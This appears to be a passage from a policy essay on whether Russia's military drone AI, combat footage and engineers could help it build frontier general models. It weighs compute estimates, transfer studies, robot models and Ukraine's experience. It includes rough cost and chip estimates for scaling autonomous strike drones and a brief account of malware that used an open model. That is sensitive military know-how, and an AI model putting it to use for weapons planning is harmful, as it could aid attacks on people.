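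The results matter more for Russia's scattered H100 servers than for its Jetsons. If the 1,111 servers from India are spread across many places, their owners could in principle still train one model together. Training gets less efficient as more machines take part, and Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one machine to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern held, the 1,111 servers would need about four times as much computation as a single cluster to get the same result. In 100 days they could do the equivalent of about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than GigaChat 4 took. Each server's 640 gigabytes of memory would limit the model to about 40 billion parameters unless the owners also divided it among servers. Dozens of companies would have to lend their most valuable machines for the 100 days, and the result would be equivalent to less than 1%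 of the computation in a frontier run.

### What drone footage could teach a general model

The war produces an enormous amount of data. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of video from drone crews. Robot models turn each camera image into tens to a few hundred tokens, as Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026) explain in *Where Does a Robot Think*. With one image per second and 200 tokens per image, the collection comes to:

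**2 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 200 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² tokens**

That is about 7% of the 20 trillion tokens that Sberbank aimed to use for GigaChat 4, so the footage isn't negligible by volume. But volume is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from data. A receiver that records 20 million numbers a second would collect 20 trillion in under 12 days, and almost all of them would be noise.

General models learn from varied data. Covenant-72B's developers trained it on about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text, then finished with a richer mixture that included about 27% instructions, 20% synthetic web text, 15% computer code and 13% mathematics. Drone footage contains thousands of views of the same fields, tree lines and vehicles. It could make a model better at understanding aerial images, but it contains very little about programming, chemistry or law. Millions of hours of it would presumably teach a model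 little more about those subjects than the first thousand.

A military could also train a general model on its written reports, intercepted conversations and maintenance records. These are more like ordinary training text and would probably help the model answer military questions. Researchers have directly tested whether training on one subject makes a model better at others.

### Experiments on narrow training

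Most of the experiments use mathematics, because a computer can check the answers. The results on transfer are mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that most models with strong gains in mathematics did not carry them over to other fields. It also compared copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning, which means trying answers and getting a reward for correct ones, generalised well, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general skills.

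*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found less transfer from reinforcement learning to other subjects. Models trained this way on mathematics improved at unfamiliar mathematics problems of every difficulty, but hardly improved at programming or science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports an intermediate result. Outside mathematics, reinforcement learning harmed performance less than imitation did, but its gains were limited.

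The closest thing to a military classifier in this research is a model that sorts reviews, and its results offer some support for transfer. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) trained language models on narrow classification tasks and tested them on school-level mathematics problems. Training on shopping and film reviews raised the mathematics score by 3 to 4.8 points, but training on mathematics lowered the scores on reviews by 1.8 to 17.5 points. The gains in mathematics seem to have come partly from better reading of sentences, which a network trained on pictures of tanks would not get.

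Skills also seem to differ in whether they benefit from almost any training. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model got better at mathematics after reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, although puzzles helped least. Its logic and puzzle skills barely improved unless it trained on logic or puzzles. A gain in mathematics after training on something else is therefore weaker evidence of broad improvement than it may seem.

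A state could get broad gains from narrow data by using a strong model as a teacher. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained small models on programming and science questions, with a larger model correcting their attempts. The small models improved at mathematics without training on any mathematics questions, and the choice of teacher affected the results more than the subject of the questions. A Russian laboratory might therefore improve a general model by having a strong Chinese model correct its answers to military questions. But as in other distillation, the improvement would come from the teacher, and ordinary questions would probably work just as well.

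Each of these researchers changed a language model's weights and then tested that same model. A drone's detector is a separate network, so improving it does not improve GigaChat. Sberbank would have to add the footage or reports to GigaChat's training, and the experiments suggest that even then GigaChat would improve little outside military subjects.

General ability tracks computing power much more closely. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* says that training with more computing power, electricity and data has consistently produced better models. Epoch AI could estimate a model's training compute from its test scores alone, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. That analysis left out reasoning models, for which the relationship may differ, and GigaChat 4's high scores for its compute suggest that newer models can depart from this pattern. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained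 with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. None came from Russia, Iran or North Korea, and GigaChat 4 would also fall below that threshold. Leading developers have since trained models well above it, and Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

### Robots and the best case for transfer

Combat recordings could be most valuable in robotics. Robot makers increasingly use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Training them requires recordings that pair a machine's camera images with the movements that followed. The internet has no large supply of these. Ordinary video is plentiful but doesn't include the commands given to a machine, so companies usually pay people to steer robots by remote control. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) notes that robotics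 companies mostly build their models on their own data.

Drone pilots do this every day. If an army records the pilot's stick movements along with the video, every flight becomes a demonstration. Suppose it flies 5,000 drones a day for ten minutes each:

**5,000 × 10 ÷ 60 × 365 ≈ 304,000 hours a year**

The American company Physical Intelligence trained π0, its 2024 robot model, on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Combat flights could supply 30 times as much in a year, recorded in real wind, smoke and jamming, with a clear sign of success or failure at the end of each flight. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) reviewed robotics research and found that robot models improve with more data, parameters and computing power, much as language models do. If they are right, a very large collection of flight data should be of some use in training robot models.

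There is also evidence that broad training helps robots. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) cites a Toyota Research Institute experiment with 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. A model first trained on many tasks matched or beat specialised models on nearly all of them. Physical Intelligence's robots can fold laundry and tidy up in homes they have never seen.

But these are the exceptions. Rivière and Denain found that developers rarely demonstrate transfer to new objects, places or tasks, and they advise readers not to assume it. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on a set of difficult household tasks, with less than nine hours of task-specific training data for most of them. Flying also requires a narrower set of controls than handling objects. A pilot controls a small drone with four main commands. Controlling a robot hand involves moving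 many joints and adjusting how firmly it grips, so hundreds of thousands of hours of flying might not teach a robot to pick up an egg.

The most successful robot models are much smaller than frontier models. In September 2026, Chiam and colleagues put most of the leading ones at 5 to 14 billion parameters. They explain that a robot maker has to fit the model to a chip the robot can carry, whereas a language-model developer can train the best model it can and find the hardware later. Nvidia's newest robot computer, the Jetson Thor, has about a tenth of a B200's computing power. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that predicts video of what will happen next, needed two large data-centre chips to choose actions seven times a second.

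| Training run | FLOP | Runs that would fit into 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detector in the example | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 11 million |
| *Agora* model, 2026 | 2.6 × 10²² | 39,000 |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence), 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² | 16,000 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2,100 |
| GR00T-N1.5 (Nvidia robot model), 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| GigaChat 4, 2026 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 200 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 |

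Epoch AI, which provides the estimates for the two robot models, says the largest models for robot arms and hands typically use about 1% as much compute as frontier models in other fields. It concludes that a lack of computing power does not seem to be holding robots back. A state with few chips and many flight recordings could therefore build a competitive robot model with a few hundred H100s. In 17 days, a thousand H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak could do as much computing as GR00T-N1.5 took.

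A model trained on battlefield recordings would still be a robot model. Developers usually build these by taking a small existing vision-language model and training it to control movement. π0 started from an open model with 3 billion parameters, and the robot company Figure used one with 7 billion, according to the full version of the same essay on the Substack newsletter ameliakmichael. The essay argues that even these small models understand scenes and instructions well enough, so a new frontier model seldom makes robots much better. None of these projects has shown that robot data makes a general model better at programming or mathematics. Battlefield recordings, if they advance AI at all, would therefore first improve drones.

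### Engineers, money and factories

Transfer through people is harder to rule out than transfer through data. An engineer who builds a drone's vision system learns to collect and label images, train networks, write fast code for Nvidia chips and diagnose model failures, all of which are useful skills on a language-model team. Drone developers also get results within days, because units at the front report which versions hit their targets and which crash. A government that sees AI help win battles may also become more willing to pay for other kinds of AI.

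In the 1960s, American missile and space programmes bought most of the early output of integrated circuits. Their orders paid for factories that could also make civilian chips, and helped manufacturers lower prices until civilian companies could afford them. By contrast, a Russian drone maker that buys a Jetson through Hong Kong does not help pay for a factory in Russia.

The skills also overlap only in part. A detector fits on one graphics card, so its developer never has to divide a model among thousands of chips. Meta split the training of Llama 3.1 405B in four ways at once, as Avraham and colleagues describe. It divided the calculations within each layer, the layers themselves, the long texts and the batches of training data, and used the fastest links for the method that exchanges the most data. DeepSeek's chips had slower links, so its engineers left out one of these methods and limited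 how many machines they sent each token to. People learn this kind of work by running large clusters, so Sberbank's engineers can learn more of it by training GigaChat than by working on drones.

War also leaves fewer specialists available for frontier work. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had left the country that year. Those who stayed can earn good money in the defence industry. Competition for chips is probably a smaller problem, at least from drone vision, because a few dozen good cards would be enough to train many detectors. WireScreen says that Russia is not developing frontier models and uses advanced chips mainly to support its defence industry. GigaChat 4 is consistent with the first claim, but the second is hard to verify because customs records rarely identify the final user.

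An investigator could measure this channel by comparing the names on Russian papers about drone vision with those on papers about language models, year by year. If researchers steadily moved from the first group to the second, and Russia then produced better models than expected from its chips, that would be evidence of transfer. DeepSeek's methods and synthetic text are simpler explanations for GigaChat 4's surprisingly good scores than help from drone engineers.

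### Ukraine as a comparison

Ukraine has as much recent experience with AI drones as any country, a large software industry and millions of hours of combat video. The bans on Russia don't apply to it, so its companies can buy H100s, rent them from American cloud providers and ask Nvidia for support. If success with military AI led to frontier AI, and Russia were held back only by a lack of chips, Ukraine should be making good progress toward frontier AI.

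Ukraine's drone work has not produced a frontier model. None of the 33 large models that Epoch AI had found by mid-2025 came from a Ukrainian developer. In late 2025 Ukraine's digital ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar chose Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, as the base for a national language model. This was a sensible way to get a good Ukrainian chatbot, but Ukraine would have had less reason to do it if its drone work had given it the means to train a strong model of its own.

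There is little sign of large clusters in Ukraine either. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* lists no installations there, though it includes some as small as 16 chips and one of 6,144 B200s that began operating in Armenia in August 2026. This is only weak evidence, because the list omits the Russian machines that Sberbank and Yandex publicised before the war.

The comparison is limited because Ukraine is poorer than Russia, Russian missiles regularly damage its power stations, and many of its engineers are in the army or abroad. Any of these could explain why it has no frontier model, and a peaceful country with the same drone industry might do better. However, Ukraine could train a model in a rented data centre abroad, out of reach of the missiles, and it has chosen to spend its money on other things. The comparison is therefore good evidence that drone skill, combat data and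 legal access to chips are not enough together to produce a frontier model, though they may still contribute.

### From general models into weapons

The movement of civilian AI into military use is easier to document than the reverse. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported an attack with malware called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, to write commands for collecting files from infected computers. The hackers had not trained the model, and they didn't need their own chips to run it because they used it through an American website.

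Chinese cases involve more conventional military uses. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used only about 100,000 military dialogues to adapt one of Meta's Llama models for gathering and processing military intelligence. They called the result ChatBIT, and it is unclear whether any unit ever used it. In 2025 the state arms company Norinco presented the P60, a military vehicle that it said could drive itself on support missions with the help of DeepSeek's models. A sales presentation is weak evidence of what a vehicle can do, but it shows that an arms maker sees a general model as something to build on.

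Drone makers can borrow from general research by fine-tuning pretrained models with their own pictures. Nvidia offers Jetson customers a catalogue of such models. Fine-tuning usually takes far fewer labelled images than training a new network, which helps an army with little data.

General models are also getting better at controlling machines directly. In tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a chat model with no training in robotics could sometimes write its own tools and walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze, or put a plate on a stove. It could not control a humanoid robot without a separate motion model. The Foundation for American Innovation essay suggests that later frontier models could do much more for robotics, such as by building realistic simulations or working out actions from ordinary video. A drone maker with access to such a model might need far fewer combat recordings,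 which would shrink Russia's advantage in experience. The essay acknowledges that this may never happen, since robots may need more data from the real world.

Russia has a documented case of a general model being used in one of its cyber weapons, but no public case of a weapons project improving one of its general models. Secrecy could hide some such improvements. But Sberbank publishes a good deal about how it trains its models, and it would have reason to mention help from the drone industry, which would fit well with its claims of technological independence.

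### Military danger without frontier capability

A state can become much more dangerous without getting closer to the AI frontier. Navigation, for example, is one of the few robot skills that already work outside the laboratory. Rivière and Denain found that autonomous robots reliably deliver food in several cities and inspect remote infrastructure, mostly with systems built for one purpose. A drone that flies itself to a city and kills people there can be equally narrow, with software that recognizes only terrain and a short list of objects.

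The computing needs of such weapons also barely grow with their number. A frontier developer that wants a better model usually has to buy more chips for training, but an army that wants more autonomous drones can copy the same finished network onto each one. If Russia went from 50 Jetson-equipped drones a day to 5,000, it would need about 1.8 million modules a year, at a cost of:

**5,000 × 365 × $249 ≈ $454 million**

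It would also need the drones, explosives and factories, and it would probably have trouble buying that many modules unnoticed, but it would not need any more H100s.

Frontier models also have other dangerous military uses, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software or helping to design weapons. A strong drone programme gives a state very little of the capability these uses require. For them, Russia, Iran and North Korea depend on what they can download, rent or get through someone else's account.
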